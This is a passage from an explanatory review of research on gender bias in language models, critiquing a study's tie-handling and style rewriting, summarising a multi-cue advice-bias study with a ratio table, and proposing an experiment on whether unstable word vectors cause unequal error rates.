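The study's closest equivalent had GPT-4 judge 105 pairs of its own replies. It rated the writer of the man-associated version more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the woman-associated version in 11, but called 67 pairs a tie. For authority, it favored the man-associated version in 39 pairs and the woman-associated version in 34, with 32 ties. Van Koevering told Dunham that the AI chose the man-associated version "most of the time". That is true only if ties are excluded, and the difference for authority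 is well within what chance could produce.

The rewriting may also have made the gap larger than it would be between real women and men. Women use tag questions about twice as often as men, according to research the study cites, but the woman-associated email requests contained about 40 times as many as the man-associated ones. Human raters also found the woman-associated versions less realistic, scoring them 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33 for the man-associated versions. The woman-associated style sometimes included explicit signs of gender, because its instructions asked GPT-4 to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". One request for a sailing instructor's cover letter acquired the phrase "her passion".

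The models might have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field consider this explanation insufficient because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. But the difference between the two styles may also explain only a small part of that variation. A gap of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size accounts for about 4% of the variation, so copying could explain the whole gap even if it explained only that much. A better test would be whether the gap remains when requests in both styles are equally complex.

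This is one of the few studies of service quality that also examined a model's hidden states. In a small Llama model, a classifier could identify the style of the request with up to 98.8% accuracy, far more reliably than the gender of the sign-off name. The names had no significant effect on the replies. The classifier's accuracy shows that the model represented the two styles very differently, but not that it represented one of them less well. The researchers also replaced the vectors for one style with those for the other, which changed the model's predictions most in the early layers. Replacing a whole request's vectors that early is almost the same as changing the request, so the result provides little evidence about gender in particular.

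### When the gender cue changes the result

Tonneau and colleagues' study of advice from language models is a strong reason not to generalise from any one experiment. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. They signalled the user's gender through first names, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In every prompt, the right advice was the same regardless of gender.

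The ratio for each cue is the average outcome for women divided by the average for men. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the cues.

| Model | Advised to see a doctor | Told the treatment is illegal | Recommended salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.977–1.007 | 0.990–1.032 | 0.976–1.007 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.994–1.007 | 1.003–1.046 | 0.976–1.004 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.985–1.001 | 0.989–1.019 | 0.999–1.007 |

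Most of the ratios are close to 1, though a ratio of 0.976 would still cost a woman about $2,200 on a salary of $90,000. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue favoured women and another favoured men, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Of the conclusions drawn from a single cue, 22.6% disagreed with the majority of cues for the same model and topic. Two testers who each used a different single cue could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which gender a model is biased against.

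The salary results contrast with those in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), which reports that a Harvard and MIT analysis of 86,000 AI responses found very different salary advice for the same job candidate depending on gender. Both findings could be correct if the studies used different models, prompts or cues. Before relying on either, a company should test its own model with the kinds of information its users provide.

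A ratio near 1 does not prove that the advice is equally good. Suppose 50 out of 100 women and 50 out of 100 men need a doctor, and a model sends 50 people from each group. If 45 of the men it sends but only 35 of the women it sends need to go, the ratio is 1, yet the model makes 10 mistakes for men and 30 for women. Noisier representations could produce this pattern. Tonneau and colleagues' other results make a hidden gap this large unlikely, because answers to the same question changed in very similar ways across groups. For Black and White users, the changes correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, and the researchers describe the results for gender as similar.

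The study did not measure embeddings, so it neither supports nor rules out unequal stability inside the models. But it suggests that if the models represent women and men unequally, the average effect on this kind of advice is small.

### An experiment that would link the steps

A researcher who can train small models could test whether unstable vectors cause worse service as follows:

1. **Choose a task with right answers.** Use pairs of texts that differ only in gendered words, such as clinical notes or reading-comprehension passages, and make sure that changing the gender does not change the answer. Include difficult cases, since easy ones can hide the gap.
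2. **Measure stability for each vocabulary.** Train the model with several random seeds and compute the neighbour overlap of matched female and male words. Measure robustness separately with small changes to the input.
3. **Make one vocabulary less stable.** Remove 50%, 75% and 90% of the training passages that contain female words, while keeping the mix of topics the same. In a second set of models, do this for male words. In a third, do it for neutral words of similar frequency.
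4. **Check that the associations stay the same.** Compare the association scores s(w, A, B) before and after the change. If they have moved, a new stereotype could explain the errors.
5. **Measure errors for each group.** Train the same kind of classifier on every model, and report missed cases and false alarms separately for texts about women and men.

If instability causes the errors, removing passages with female words from the training text should increase errors mainly on texts about women, and removing more passages should increase them further. Removing passages with male words should increase errors mainly on texts about men. If errors rise equally for both groups in every version, the smaller amount of training text is the more likely cause.

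A smaller gap between the groups' error rates requires more test texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2.3% and 7.7% at the 0.05 level, a researcher needs about 250 separate texts per group. For rates of 2.3% and 2.8%, the number rises to almost 16,000. Matched pairs can reduce these numbers, but more texts cannot make up for training too few models, because a single random seed can shift the results for every text about women in the same direction.

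Researchers could instead take a large chat model with open weights, add random noise to its hidden states at "she" and "her", then add the same amount at "he" and "his", and compare the errors. This would show how sensitive the model's answers are to noise in each set of words. To estimate how much worse the model already performs for women, they would also need to know how much noisier its vectors for female words are without the added noise.
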